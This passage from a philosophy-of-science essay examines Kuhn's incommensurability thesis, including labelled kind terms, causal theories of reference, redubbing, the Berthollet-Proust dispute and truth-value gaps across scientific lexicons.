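Suppose a northern miner learns the southern word and starts to speak of "redstone in the southerners' sense", much as a historian speaks of a "planet in Ptolemy's sense". The label lets the miner pick out samples of redstone and work out what a southerner would expect of them, including that B will dissolve in acid. The miner does not share that expectation. McDonough likewise distinguishes understanding a system of kinds from endorsing it. A historian can master the kinds of phlogiston chemistry, the eighteenth-century theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, without believing that those kinds describe combustion well.

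Kuhn described the device himself. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he wrote that someone who has learned a second lexicon can join it to the first, but he called the enrichment "peculiar" because the added terms serve only special purposes, such as writing history or certain sorts of fiction. In *The Road Since Structure*, he put a historian's restatements of past beliefs in the same class as metaphor and held that, unlike the original statements, they are not candidates for truth or falsity. He therefore accepted that a foreign kind term can enter the language in some form, but denied that it can enter as a working kind term.

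His remark about restatements is right about a historian who, while explaining Ptolemy, writes that the planets travel around the Earth. The historian has not made an astronomical error. But the remark does not hold for every sentence that contains a labelled term. "The Sun is a planet in Ptolemy's sense" is true and "the Earth is a planet in Ptolemy's sense" is false, as anyone who can read Ptolemy can check. Likewise, the northern miner can truly say that B is redstone in the southerners' sense.

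Labelled terms can also do more than Kuhn's comparison with fiction suggests. The northern miner can reason that if redstone is a good basis for expectations, B will dissolve in acid, and then test a piece. If it dissolves, and further tests give similar results, the northern miners have grounds for removing the label and grouping B with C. A label therefore lets people consider a classification before they accept it. Kuhn needed something like this to be possible, since he held that members of a community can evaluate a theory whose acceptance would change their lexicon, provided that most of the old and new lexicons coincide.

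The test works because both communities mean the same by "acid" and "dissolves". If these words belonged to the disputed cluster, the miners might not agree on what they had seen. Kuhn wrote more generally that evidence plays the same role for two communities only where their lexicons match, and that there are always a great many areas where they do. How far labelled import can help in a real dispute therefore depends on how much of the vocabulary for describing the evidence is also in dispute, which the no-overlap principle does not determine.

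### Words, concepts or expectations

Kuhn's argument might rule out importing a word, importing a concept, or holding two sets of expectations at once. The word is not the problem, because the northern miners could give redstone any name they liked and B would still be subject to conflicting expectations. Kuhn would have agreed, since he explained in a note to *Dubbing and Redubbing* that he was concerned with conceptual categories in general, including those one might reasonably attribute to animals.

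Kuhn's description of those categories can suggest that the bar applies to concepts. In *The Road Since Structure* he compared a taxonomy to one operating mode of a mental module, a mode that limits "the set of beliefs it is possible to conceive". But he also insisted that people can become bilingual, which would be impossible if these limits were permanent. The limits can therefore apply only while a person is working in that mode, so one mind can contain both concepts, as a bilingual's does.

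A person can understand and use two conflicting sets of expectations, but cannot consistently accept both about the same object. McDonough imagines a scientist who works under one theory in the laboratory by day and develops an alternative in the evening. She understands and uses both sets of expectations. It is also possible to use both at the same time. A miner who doubts which grouping is right can give weight to each by putting the chance that B dissolves at one half. But nobody can consistently expect outright both that B will dissolve and that it will not.

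Understood this way, it looks like the ordinary demand for consistency, which also prevents anyone from believing both that all swans are white and that some are black. A defender of Kuhn can reply that the two conflicts have to be resolved differently. Someone who meets a black swan gives up one generalisation but keeps the kind "swan". If B dissolves in acid, the northern miners have reason to doubt whether they can base any expectation on the kind "greystone". Even then, the result does not determine how they should regroup their ores, because, as Andersen observes, an anomaly shows that a bundle has failed but not what should replace it.

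The reply identifies a real difference, but only one of degree. The platypus lays eggs and suckles its young. Zoologists eventually classified it as a mammal, gave up the expectation that all mammals bear live young, and kept most of their other beliefs about mammals. Kuhn commented that being a mammal was then no longer what it had been. One could equally say that zoologists had dropped a generalisation about mammals, just as they would have dropped "all swans are white" on finding a black swan.

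Kuhn defended his rejection of point-by-point comparison in a text published posthumously in 2022, which McDowell quotes. He argued that "comparison requires simultaneous access to the things being compared", and that the no-overlap principle bars such access. "Access" can mean either understanding both kinds or relying on both as guides to how B will behave. Understanding both is enough to derive the two predictions about B and write them side by side, and a labelled term is enough for that understanding. Relying on both is impossible where they conflict, but a comparison doesn't require it.

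## Comparing theories by what their terms refer to

The northern and southern miners contradict each other about ore B because both are talking about it, and they can do this without meaning the same thing by any of their words for ores. Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher, made the general point against Kuhn and Feyerabend in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967), long before Kuhn formulated the no-overlap principle. This point is the main support for the charge of idleness, because it suggests that scientists can compare theories they cannot translate.

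### Conflict without shared meaning

Scheffler relied on the distinction between sense and reference. As Sankey presents the argument, two statements can agree or disagree if their terms refer to the same things, even if the terms differ in sense. Suppose one observer says the morning star has an atmosphere, and another says the evening star has none. Both names refer to Venus, so one observer is wrong.

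Kuhn's examples are less simple, because "planet" did not keep the same extension. In 1971 the philosopher Michael Martin pointed out that overlapping extensions are enough. Let F and H be kind terms from two theories, and let G be a property that both theories describe in the same way. Consider two statements:

- every F is G;
- no H is G.

If anything is both F and H, these statements cannot both be true, because that thing would have to be both G and not G. In the miners' case, F is greystone, H is redstone, G is resistance to acid, and B is the ore that belongs to both kinds.

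Martin's condition fits Kuhn's cases well, since kinds that cross always have overlapping extensions. The overlap that supposedly keeps the Ptolemaic term "planet" out of Copernican astronomy therefore also ensures that both theories contain claims about some of the same bodies, such as Mars.

Statements with overlapping terms do not always conflict. For example, "some greystone is heavy" and "some redstone is not heavy" can both be true. The argument also assumes that both sides apply G to the same things, as the miners do when they test for resistance to acid.

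Sankey reports that Kuhn and Feyerabend answered Scheffler by saying that reference changes along with sense in the cases that interested them. This answer had some force, because Scheffler had shown that a term can change its sense and keep its reference, but not that scientific terms generally do. Sankey concludes that the appeal to reference only moved the dispute to the question of how scientific terms get their reference.

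### How a term gets its reference

On the older, descriptive theory, a term refers to whatever fits the description that its users associate with it. A new scientific theory often brings new descriptions, and if these fit different things, the reference changes. On the causal theory of Kripke and Putnam, speakers introduce a term by applying it to a sample, which philosophers call a baptism or dubbing, and the term refers to the sample's kind. Later speakers learn the term from earlier ones, in a chain that leads back to the sample, and so refer to the same kind, which means a chemist can be wrong about nearly everything to do with gold and still be talking about gold.

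Kuhn's answer to Scheffler would fail if the pure causal theory were correct, but Sankey thinks the theory is untenable. It does not allow a term's reference to change after the baptism, although "electron" once referred to a unit of electric charge and now refers to a particle. It also leaves unclear which kind a sample represents. The philosopher Kim Sterelny imagined a visitor to Mars who points at a catlike animal and names it a "schmat". Pointing does not settle whether other schmats must belong to the same species or the same sex, or need only be animals. The theory also makes it too easy for theoretical terms to refer. If "phlogiston" names whatever causes fire, it refers to oxygen, although nothing has the properties that chemists attributed to phlogiston.

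Sankey's own theory, causal descriptivism, keeps the causal link and adds what these difficulties require:

- For an observable kind, contact with a sample fixes the reference together with a minimal description, such as "species" or "liquid", which says what sort of kind the speaker means.
- For something unobservable, speakers describe the causal role through which it produces certain observable effects. If nothing plays that role, the term refers to nothing.
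- Later use can change the reference. Each time speakers apply a word to something in front of them, they anchor it again, and if they start anchoring it in members of another kind, it comes to refer to that kind.
- A term can have several ways of getting its reference at once. Some uses may depend on samples and others on a description, and scientists treat these as two routes to the same thing.

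Sankey then assumes that a translator must preserve how a term gets its reference. On this assumption, translation can fail because the other theory rules out the description that fixes the term's reference. For example, a follower of the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier cannot introduce a term for "the substance that burning bodies give off", because in Lavoisier's chemistry burning bodies take something in. Translation can also fail because two ways of picking out the same kind in one theory pick out different things in the other. Before Copernicus, an astronomer could pick out the planets by pointing to Mars and Venus, or by describing them as the bodies that wander against the stars. For a Copernican, pointing to Mars and Venus picks out a kind that includes the Earth, whereas the description picks out a group that includes the Sun and the Moon.

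The theories in both examples can be compared, because comparison requires less than translation does. A Copernican who has no equivalent for the old word "planet" still knows that it applied to Mars, and can check what Ptolemaic astronomers predicted about Mars. Sankey also thinks that references change piecemeal, since speakers usually defer to earlier use. The descriptions that accompany samples also contain so little that scientists can revise most of their beliefs about a kind without changing those descriptions.

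Sankey's theory thus predicts that translation fails while comparison succeeds, but both predictions are conditional. The first depends on his demanding standard for translation, since more terms would count as translatable if translators had to preserve only truth values. Whether comparison succeeds depends on the history of each term, and Sankey admits that modified causal theories count less decisively against Kuhn than the original version appeared to.

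Andersen objects that the causal theory assumes what Kuhn denied, that nature is divided into kinds whether or not anyone has classified it. On the causal theory, gold is such a kind, and a hidden structure makes each sample gold. The objection is fair against anyone who argues from sameness of kind, but Martin's argument needs only individual things to which both communities apply their terms. Kuhn accepted that there are such things. In a note that McDowell quotes, he praised the causal theory for tracing individual bodies such as the Sun, the Moon and the Earth through the Copernican revolution, and denied only that it could trace the kind "planet".

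### Sankey's dilemma

In *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis*, Sankey distinguishes two meanings of incommensurability. If it means that scientists cannot compare the content of two theories, he expects few cases or none, because shared or overlapping reference makes comparison possible. If it means only that they cannot translate the special vocabulary of one theory into that of the other, there may well be cases. But he thinks nothing substantive then remains of the thesis, and "one wonders what all the fuss was about". Scientists can still choose rationally between the theories and understand each other, and a later theory can add to what people know about the things an earlier theory described.

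Hoyningen-Huene and the philosopher Eric Oberheim had objected in 2009 that neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend made the claim Sankey was attacking, that incommensurability prevents rational comparison of content. According to them, both said that scientists can compare incommensurable theories by their empirical predictions. Sankey answers that they confuse comparing what two theories assert with having a rational basis for choosing between them. Scientists might, for instance, prefer the simpler of two theories even if no statement in either contradicted a statement in the other.

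Feyerabend's texts support Sankey's reading of him. Feyerabend wrote that incommensurable theories may have no comparable consequences, "observational or otherwise", and that comparison by content was "of course out". He thought critics of such theories would need methods that do not compare one statement with another.

Hoyningen-Huene and Oberheim are mostly right about Kuhn, as Sankey accepts. Kuhn granted that shared terms are enough for the comparisons that theory choice needs. In McDowell's example, Newton's and Einstein's theories lead to different predictions about the perihelion of Mercury, the planet's closest point to the Sun. Supporters of both theories agree on what a perihelion is and which planet is Mercury, so they can check the predictions even if they mean different things by "mass". Kuhn also allowed that scientists can often identify what a term refers to even when they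 cannot translate it.

Sankey's critics therefore free Kuhn from the claim that content is incomparable, but leave him with untranslatability. To escape the dilemma, a defender must find a consequence of untranslatability that Sankey overlooked. Sankey considers the consequences for rational choice, communication and the growth of knowledge, but there may be others. Kuhn thought incommensurability also affects how evidence bears on a choice between theories. His reasons begin with his account of reference, which is closer to the causal theory than many of his critics supposed.

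### Gold, water and planet

McDowell points out that Kuhn called the causal theory's analysis of reference "a great advance". But Kuhn doubted that a single dubbing could permanently fix the reference of a kind term. He used "redubbing" to mean fixing an existing kind term's reference again, possibly to a different kind. *Dubbing and Redubbing* argued that kind terms keep their reference only between one dubbing and the next.

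Part of Kuhn's reason was that teaching someone a term for a kind takes more than teaching them a name for an individual. One meeting is enough to teach someone a person's name. But a student who sees the needle of a galvanometer move, and is told that electric charge moved it, will not yet know that "electric charge" also applies in a thunderstorm, or that a magnet can move the needle in the same way. To learn the term, the student needs several examples, along with cases to which it does not apply. Kuhn thought that scientists sometimes change the examples from which people learn a term, and that some of these changes are more than adjustments.

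Kuhn thought the causal theory comes closest to being right for gold. Gold occurs in many places, is easy to recognise, and has practical uses. McDowell adds that its importance in trade gave people a reason to distinguish it carefully from lookalikes such as pyrite, and that these contrasts survived into modern chemistry. Specialists now identify gold as the substance with atomic number 79 and can test for it with X-ray spectroscopy. Apart from impurities and forgeries, they pick out the same things people did before. Kuhn therefore found it reasonable to say, with Putnam, that the word "gold" has always referred to the same substance.

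Kuhn had a reservation even here, because what counts as pure gold depends partly on theory. By the modern criterion, a single atom with a different atomic number is an impurity. In antiquity, people thought gold ripened in the earth, changing gradually from lead through iron and silver. On that view, no single form of matter is simply gold. Kuhn thought the ancients were not always mistaken when they called something gold that a modern chemist would not.

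Putnam treated "water" in the same way, arguing that it already referred to H₂O in 1750, before anyone knew water's composition. Kuhn replied that ice and steam are also H₂O, whereas chemists in 1750 considered liquidity essential to water. Some of them used the word for liquids in general. When chemists reclassified the states of matter in the 1780s, they had to change the samples from which people learned most of the basic chemical terms, which Kuhn regarded as a redubbing.

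A modern chemist can still say that what most chemists called water in 1750 was liquid H₂O. But this description uses two properties, and each alone applies to more things than the two do together. Kuhn thought this reopened a problem the causal theory was supposed to solve. If a kind depends on two properties, one can ask why it doesn't depend on three or four, and which of them are essential. It is then unclear, for example, whether heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is really water.

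Putnam had supported his view with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. He thought visitors from Earth would report that "water" means XYZ there. Kuhn thought they would report a serious error in chemistry, because a substance with such a complicated formula would be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures. In his view, a formula such as H₂O belongs to a theory that predicts how the substance behaves, so Putnam could not change the formula without changing the behaviour.

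Water is not a strong example of incommensurability, however. Kuhn conceded in a note that in everyday life people have used "water" much as they have used "gold", so the redubbing affected only specialists. Even for most specialists, the old kind falls entirely within the new one, since all liquid water is H₂O. A chemist after the 1780s could test earlier chemists' claims on a flask of what they called water, including the claim that it cannot be broken down into other substances.

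"Planet" underwent a more disruptive change, because the old and new kinds overlap but neither contains the other. McDowell connects the older grouping with naked-eye observation and the needs of calendar-keeping. After Copernicus, those features no longer determined what counted as a planet. "Mars" still referred to the same body, but for Kuhn what it was to be a planet had changed.

A causal theorist might reply that "planet" had the same reference all along. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, Kripke required only that most of the original sample belong to one kind. Five of the seven Ptolemaic planets are also planets by Copernican standards, so one could say that the word always referred to the Copernican kind, and that Ptolemy was wrong to include the Sun and the Moon and to leave out the Earth. This would make comparison easy, but it treats the Sun and the Moon as contamination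 in the sample, when they were standard members of the old kind. Sankey does not need this reply, since he lists "planet" among the plausible examples of a term that changed its reference.

### What redubbing does to the referential argument

McDowell concludes that citing the causal theory is not enough to refute the late thesis. For each of Kuhn's examples, a critic would also have to show that scientists did not redub the term. McDowell rejects Sankey's claim that Kuhn assumed throughout his career that descriptions determine reference. In McDowell's view, Kuhn was concerned with how a community sorts actual things into groups, and this sorting does not depend on prior descriptions. People can recognise a face, for example, without a list of its features.

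McDowell thinks that some of Kuhn's defenders misread him too. The philosophers Rupert Read and Wes Sharrock think Kuhn demolished the causal theory and showed that reference matters less than meaning or use. McDowell replies that Kuhn still regarded the causal theory as "a significant technique" for tracing continuities and differences between successive theories.

Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, attributes to Kuhn the view that networks of similarities and differences determine the reference of kind terms. People store descriptive content in these networks, and they need it to keep the boundaries between kinds sharp. McDowell objects that this makes Kuhn an unusual sort of descriptivist, and points to Kuhn's view that speakers need to share only the structure of their lexicon. But the two readings are closer than McDowell's criticism suggests,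 because Kuukkanen also holds that people first form the groupings without any description.

Sankey's theory already allows for redubbing, because it lets later use change a term's reference. It differs from Kuhn's mainly in that Sankey expects such changes to be piecemeal, while Kuhn thought that related terms change together. Before Newton, for instance, people who studied motion regarded some circular motions, such as that of a spinning top, as free of force. To reclassify these as forced, they also had to reclassify motion in a straight line at constant speed as force-free, and to learn "mass" and "weight" from new examples. Kuhn's view is more convincing for terms that people learn as a group.

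Even when a whole group of terms changes, their old and new extensions can still overlap, as they did for "planet". Unstable reference is therefore a problem for Scheffler's original argument, which requires terms to refer to the same things, but not for Martin's version, which requires only overlap. McDowell asks critics to show that no redubbing took place, but they only need to show that what a term referred to before the redubbing overlaps with what it referred to afterward.

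Terms that fail to refer are harder to handle. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that when the English chemist Joseph Priestley spoke of "dephlogisticated air", he was sometimes referring to oxygen. Kuhn agreed that historians can use something like the causal theory to identify what the phlogiston chemists' terms referred to, at least when they referred to anything, but he regarded this as only a first step toward interpretation. McDowell adds that "phlogiston" itself sometimes referred to hydrogen and sometimes to nothing.

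A term that refers to nothing has an empty extension, which cannot overlap with any other. Chemists then have to compare the theories through other statements, such as those about whether a burning body gains or loses weight. Lavoisier's work shows that they could. Before he had any part in discovering oxygen, he was convinced that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere, and he later identified which part. McDowell points out that Lavoisier could not have pursued the question of which part it was through the change of theory unless some of his concepts had survived it.

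### Berthollet, Proust and the diluted acid

The dispute between Berthollet and Proust is a good test of the referential argument, because the two chemists could examine the same samples and agree on how they behaved. For example, sulphuric acid gives off heat when mixed with water, and chemists can make the mixture at any strength.

| Sample | Heat or another sign of reaction when it forms? | Constant proportions? | Berthollet's classification | Proust's classification |
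|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Yes | Yes | Compound | Compound |
| Sulphuric acid diluted with water | Yes | No | Compound | Mixture |
| Sand stirred into iron filings | No | No | Mixture | Mixture |

The second and third columns describe the samples in terms both chemists could accept. They disagreed about whether all compounds obey the law of constant proportions. As Bird recounts, critics of the law cited solutions as compounds that broke it. Proust could answer that solutions were mixtures, so they did not count against the law. Alloys and combinations of gases raised the same problem.

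Sankey's account of why translation fails applies here. Berthollet could pick out compounds by pointing to samples such as water, or by describing them as the products of reactions that give off heat or show some other sign. Both methods picked out the same kind for him. For Proust they picked out two different groups, because pointing to water picked out a kind with constant proportions, while the description also covered diluted acid.

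Comparison is less straightforward. Writing "compound-B" for Berthollet's kind and "compound-P" for Proust's, one can state the facts as follows:

- some compounds-B vary in their proportions;
- no compounds-P vary in their proportions.

These statements are compatible, and both chemists could accept them. The apparent contradiction arose because they used one word for two overlapping kinds. Sankey says that when two theories conflict over a particular state of affairs, scientists can decide between them empirically. But Berthollet and Proust had no disagreement about the acid that further tests could have settled. Proust's version of the law was also hard to refute, because he did not count a product with variable proportions as a compound.

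The dispute was more than verbal, however. Berthollet thought that dissolving involved the same chemical affinities as other reactions. Proust's classification implied that constant proportions marked out a distinct kind of process. Each classification therefore led to expectations about cases nobody had yet examined.

Evidence from elsewhere eventually favoured Proust. The English chemist John Dalton proposed that elements consist of atoms, which combine in small whole numbers. This explains why some substances have constant proportions, and it leads to a new prediction about elements that form more than one compound. Carbon, for instance, forms two common oxides, and one contains twice as much oxygen as the other for the same weight of carbon. Anyone with a good balance could check such results, whatever they meant by "compound".

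Bird cautions that history cannot show that no other hypothesis would have done for Berthollet's theory what Dalton's hypothesis did for Proust's theory. But this is true of any defeated theory, even one whose supporters shared all their words with their opponents, so it is not specific to incommensurability.

Sankey is right that shared terms such as "weight" and "heat" let chemists bring evidence to bear on the dispute. But even with a complete description of the diluted acid in those terms, they could not have determined whether the acid counted against the law of constant proportions. They also had to know which substances the law covered, and Berthollet and Proust disagreed about that.

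### What a point-by-point comparison would add

Kuhn rejected point-by-point comparison of theories, but Sankey finds it unclear whether he was thereby denying some comparison of content. Bird reads Kuhn as excluding only certain kinds of comparison, and notes that the comparisons that matter need not all be of those kinds.

A dispute about gravity shows what a point-by-point comparison is like. The point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth slowly moves around the Earth, and Newton could account for at most half of this movement. According to Bird, the eighteenth-century mathematicians Leonhard Euler and Alexis Clairaut considered small changes to the law of gravity. One of the formulas, with the units chosen to keep it simple, was

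F = (m₁m₂/r²)(1 + k/r²),

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and k is a small constant. If k is zero, the formula is Newton's law. Both sides used "force", "mass" and "distance" in the same way, so they could reduce the disagreement to the value of one number and let measurements of the Moon's orbit bear on it directly.

No such number separated Berthollet from Proust, or Ptolemy from Copernicus, so their theories have to be compared through the objects and descriptions they share. An astronomer can use each theory to predict where Mars will appear on a given night, and then look. If one theory predicts better over many nights, that is a reason to prefer it. But a wrong Ptolemaic prediction does not show which statement in the theory is at fault, or whether the problem is the classification itself.

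Labelled terms allow more precision. An astronomer can truly say that, of the seven planets in Ptolemy's sense, only the Moon travels around the Earth. This sentence corrects Ptolemy on a specific point, and a follower of Ptolemy could understand and deny it. Kuhn therefore exaggerated how much the lack of a common lexicon rules out. But the sentence doesn't settle which grouping of the heavenly bodies astronomers should rely on when they discover a new body.

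With a point-by-point comparison, scientists could settle that choice directly by observation, as they do the value of k. Without one, they have to judge how well each classification works over many cases, including some, like the oxides of carbon, that were not part of the original dispute. Kuhn reached a similarly moderate conclusion in a late text that McDowell quotes, writing that there can be good reasons why only one of two competing beliefs survives, and that these reasons rest most fundamentally on observation. He rejected only the standard picture, in which scientists compare both beliefs with the same evidence and choose between them on that basis.

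Sankey's dilemma does not account for one small consequence, which is that even a shared vocabulary does not guarantee that observation will settle a dispute quickly. For example, Clairaut eventually found that the discrepancy in the Moon's motion came from an incomplete calculation and that Newton's law needed no correction.

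## What untranslatability implies for thought, truth and progress

Kuhn thought that untranslatability had larger consequences than slow agreement between rival scientists. In a 1993 reply to his critics, which Sankey quotes at length, he drew these conclusions:

- Some statements are inexpressible in another lexicon. In the modern lexicon, certain of Aristotle's propositions about motion are "simply ineffable".
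- People can judge truth only within a lexicon. A lexicon is a convention, as the meanings of words are, so it is neither true nor false itself, and only practical reasons can justify changing it.
- No shared measure shows that modern claims about force and motion are closer to the truth than Aristotle's, or that his are closer than ours.

Kuhn inferred directly from inexpressibility that there is no shared measure. He also denied that truth is a relation between beliefs and a mind-independent world. A critic can accept that exact translation fails and still reject both conclusions, because each needs a further assumption about language or the world.

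### Whether a lexicon limits what people can think

Mayoral de Lucas (2017), in *Mundos fenoménicos y léxicos científicos*, uses Kuhn's unpublished lectures to explain what he meant by inexpressibility. Kuhn held that a proposition keeps its truth value across communities, but that a community with a different lexicon may be unable to formulate it. He therefore disagreed with relativists about truth, who hold that the same proposition can be true for one community and false for another. When a Ptolemaic astronomer says that the Sun is a planet and a modern astronomer says that it isn't, they do not contradict each other, because their sentences express different propositions. Kuhn thus rejected what the philosopher Jerrold Katz called the principle of effability, that every natural language can express every proposition.

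Kuhn rejected the claim that any language can express anything thinkable. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a language. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, separates a natural language such as English from the special vocabularies it contains. English can absorb new words without limit, so it can come to express anything anyone can think. A theory's vocabulary can't include a term that purports to refer to something the theory rules out. Aristotle's propositions may therefore be inexpressible in the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics, while a historian who has added Aristotle's terms to English can state them there. On this view, people who use a theory can still express ideas that its vocabulary can't.

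The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that even this much made sense. As Sankey reports the objection, people who argue for incommensurability fall into paradox by translating what they call untranslatable. Kuhn explains in English what Ptolemy meant by "planet", and if his readers understand him, that meaning could apparently already be expressed in English. Putnam similarly called it "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then to describe them at length.

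Kuhn replied that a bilingual can understand what she cannot translate. Sankey defends this by pointing out that translation is a relation between two languages, whereas understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Children learn their first language without having another to translate it into, and a bilingual can understand either of her languages without translating it into the other.

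This answers the charge that nobody could understand an untranslatable theory, but Davidson's objection also concerns how anyone could describe one. A historian has to convey the old concept to readers who know only modern English. She can teach it with the examples and contrasts from which Ptolemaic astronomers learned it. Her readers learn new vocabulary in the process, so her success does not show that English could already express the concept.

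The philosopher Peter Achinstein objected that people usually learn new theories through explanations in words they already know, rather than as infants learn to speak. Sankey largely agrees, because rival scientists share a natural language, most of which is not in dispute. But he grants that some of a theory's content may be impossible to express in terms independent of that theory. A newcomer must then learn the theory's vocabulary in the context of the theory.

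Another version of the objection relies on the principle of charity, which Davidson used in his account of interpretation. Interpreters who follow it assume that most of what strangers say is true. If an interpreter applies it by matching the strangers' sentences with sentences of her own that she believes, she is already translating. Sankey replies that she can make the assumption without matching sentences. For scientific theories, he recommends the weaker assumption that past scientists were rational given their evidence, because the history of science is largely one of false theories giving way to better but still false ones.

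Kuhn's remark that a lexicon limits the beliefs people can conceive partly resembles the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's view that language shapes thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Philosophy of Linguistics* quotes Whorf as writing that we cannot talk at all without accepting our language's classification of data. But Whorf attributed this classification more to grammar than to vocabulary, whereas Kuhn's limits arise in small clusters of kind terms, and an adult can learn a rival cluster.

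Kuhn was more careful elsewhere. According to *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability* (Wang, 2002), he distinguished the possible worlds that people can conceive from those they can specify in a given lexicon. People can specify a world that contains square circles without being able to conceive it, and a physicist can conceive a Newtonian world without being able to specify it in the language of relativity theory. If so, scientists can think beyond the lexicon they currently use.

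### Whether each lexicon has its own world

Kuhn also compared the lexicon to Immanuel Kant's categories, the basic concepts that Kant argued all experience must conform to. Wang quotes Kuhn as saying that the lexicon "supplies preconditions of possible experience". Elsewhere, Kuhn reasoned that if truth is correspondence with the real world, the world itself must somehow depend on the lexicon.

Together, Whorf's and Kant's ideas would unify Kuhn's conclusions. If a lexicon both limits what a community can think and helps make the world it thinks about, then Aristotle's statements concern a different world from Newton's. The truth of one man's statements then has no bearing on the truth of the other's, and nobody can measure both against a single reality. But these assumptions make it hard to explain how a bilingual could know both worlds, or why observations should ever cause trouble for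 a lexicon that helped make the things observed.

Hoyningen-Huene's interpretation of Kuhn addresses the problem of observation. As Sankey describes it, there is one world-in-itself, which a revolution leaves unchanged, and many phenomenal worlds, each of which arises from the world-in-itself together with a community's concepts. Scientists can know only a phenomenal world. But the world-in-itself resists some ways of classifying things, and this resistance helps produce the anomalies that lead scientists to change their concepts.

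Sankey finds this position unstable, because anyone who knows that reality is unknowable already knows something about it. Resistance is also a causal notion, and if independent objects can cause anomalies, there is no evident reason why scientists' words could not be causally linked to those objects and so refer to them. Hoyningen-Huene himself allows that terms from the old and new lexicons sometimes refer to the same things. Sankey concludes that speaking of different phenomenal worlds differs little from saying, more simply, that people hold different beliefs about one world and classify its contents differently.

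Mayoral de Lucas defends Kuhn by stressing that the mind contributes to the world without controlling it. Within a lexicon, experiments can still confirm or refute scientists' hypotheses in the usual way. This answers the objection that, on Kuhn's view, believing something makes it true. But it does not explain why a statement's truth should have no bearing on statements in another lexicon, since the same independent background affects both communities.

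The extent of Kuhn's Kantianism is open to dispute. Kuhn called Kant "a revelation" when recalling an undergraduate course, but Patton notes in *Kuhn's Kantian Dimensions* that by March 1949 he had not read the whole of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. She sees Kant in Kuhn's idea that scientists need a framework before they can make sense of claims about objects, but not in his emphasis on how scientists learn a framework through initiation into a community. This difference weakens the argument for separate worlds, because scientists who can learn a second framework are not confined to the first.

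### Calling old statements true or false

If truth made sense only within a lexicon, nobody could say in one language that Ptolemy was wrong and Copernicus right. Sankey argues that part of ordinary English is enough to say this. Logicians call the language under discussion the object language and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage. In a Latin grammar written in English, Latin is the object language and English the metalanguage. English can likewise serve as the metalanguage for both astronomers' lexicons.

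Here is how the method applies to "every planet travels around the Earth":

1. Mention the sentence without asserting it, and specify that it belongs to Ptolemaic astronomy.
2. State what its terms apply to. In that vocabulary, "planet" applies to seven bodies, including the Sun and Mars but not the Earth.
3. State when it is true. It is true if and only if each of these seven bodies travels around the Earth.
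4. Find out whether they do. Mars does not, so the sentence is false.

By the same method, the Copernican sentence "every planet travels around the Sun" is true. A speaker can state both verdicts in English, although neither astronomer's word "planet" translates the other's. The no-overlap principle allows this because the speaker only mentions the two words and doesn't use either to form expectations.

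A list of the seven Ptolemaic planets is enough to evaluate a statement about those seven bodies. A statement about how any planet must behave, including undiscovered ones, is harder to evaluate from a list, because the speaker would have to know what would have counted as an eighth Ptolemaic planet. That takes a bilingual's knowledge of how the Ptolemaic lexicon worked, which Kuhn agreed historians can acquire.

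Sankey accepts that lexicons are conventional but denies that this affects truth. The name "Mars" is a convention, but whether Mars travels around the Earth depends on Mars. People also use a lexicon to make claims about which kinds of things exist, and those claims can be false. The miners' word "redstone" is neither true nor false, but the claim that redstone is a good basis for expectations is true or false, and the miners can test it with acid. Kuhn was therefore wrong to say that a lexicon can be justified only on practical grounds.

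### Statements that lack a truth value

The method depends on stating what the old terms apply to. Some old terms may apply to nothing, and Wang argues that sentences containing such terms are often neither true nor false. Wang regards untranslatability as the wrong basis for Kuhn's thesis and starts from a proposal in *The Road Since Structure*. Kuhn suggested there that one should evaluate a statement in two stages, by asking whether it is a candidate for truth or falsity in a given lexicon and then, if it is, whether the evidence supports it. Wang's reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

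1. A lexicon determines which possible situations its speakers can specify.
2. A sentence has a truth value in a language only if it describes one of those situations.
3. Where the structures of two lexicons do not match, central sentences of one describe situations that speakers of the other cannot specify.
4. These sentences are true or false in their own language but have no truth value in the other.

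Wang calls the result a truth-value gap and gives an example from physics. In Newton's theory, two events either happen at the same time or do not. In Einstein's, the order of some pairs of events depends on the coordinate system. The sentence "these two events are simultaneous" therefore has no truth value for such a pair if no coordinate system is given.

Another example comes from traditional Chinese medicine, which attributes disease to an imbalance between yin and yang. A physician in this tradition may say that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. In Wang's account, a Western physician could not tell whether anything had been asserted, so she would not call the statement false.

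Wang holds that such gaps disrupt communication because they disable Kuhn's rule against asserting both a statement and its contrary. If P is neither true nor false, then "P and not P" is also neither true nor false, so it no longer counts as an error under the rule. On this view, people who deny that another community's central sentences have a truth value no longer take part in that community's conversation.

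If this account is right, incommensurability can leave a sentence without a truth value, which ordinary meaning change does not do. Wang argues that a truth-value gap implies untranslatability, but not the reverse. A new meaning for "mass" would not by itself deprive the Newtonian sentence "the mass of a particle does not change with its velocity" of a truth value. According to Wang, the sentence loses its truth value because it presupposes that properties such as mass belong to an object by itself and change only through direct physical interaction, and that principle does not hold in relativity theory.

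The contrast with ordinary cases is less secure than it looks. English without the word "tulip" cannot specify a situation as one that contains tulips, so by step 2 "tulips are red" would have no truth value in that language. Wang can exclude this case by requiring that the two taxonomies be unmatchable, but the main test for unmatchability is whether their kinds overlap in a way that breaks the no-overlap principle. Ptolemy's "planet" then differs from "tulip" because of that principle, not because of the truth-value gap.

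Wang and Sankey agree that translation fails, so sentences that Wang regards as central to their theories provide a test of whether a metalanguage can still deliver verdicts on them:

| Sentence | What someone outside the theory may reject | Verdict in an English metalanguage |
|---|---|---|
| "Planets revolve about the earth" (Ptolemaic) | The grouping of the seven bodies as a kind | False |
| "Element *a* contains more phlogiston than element *b*" | The existence of phlogiston | False, or neither true nor false |
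| "These two events are simultaneous" (Newtonian) | An order of time independent of coordinate systems | No truth value for some pairs of events |
| "An excess of yin causes a painful spleen" | The existence of yin | None until the speaker has learned what "yin" means |

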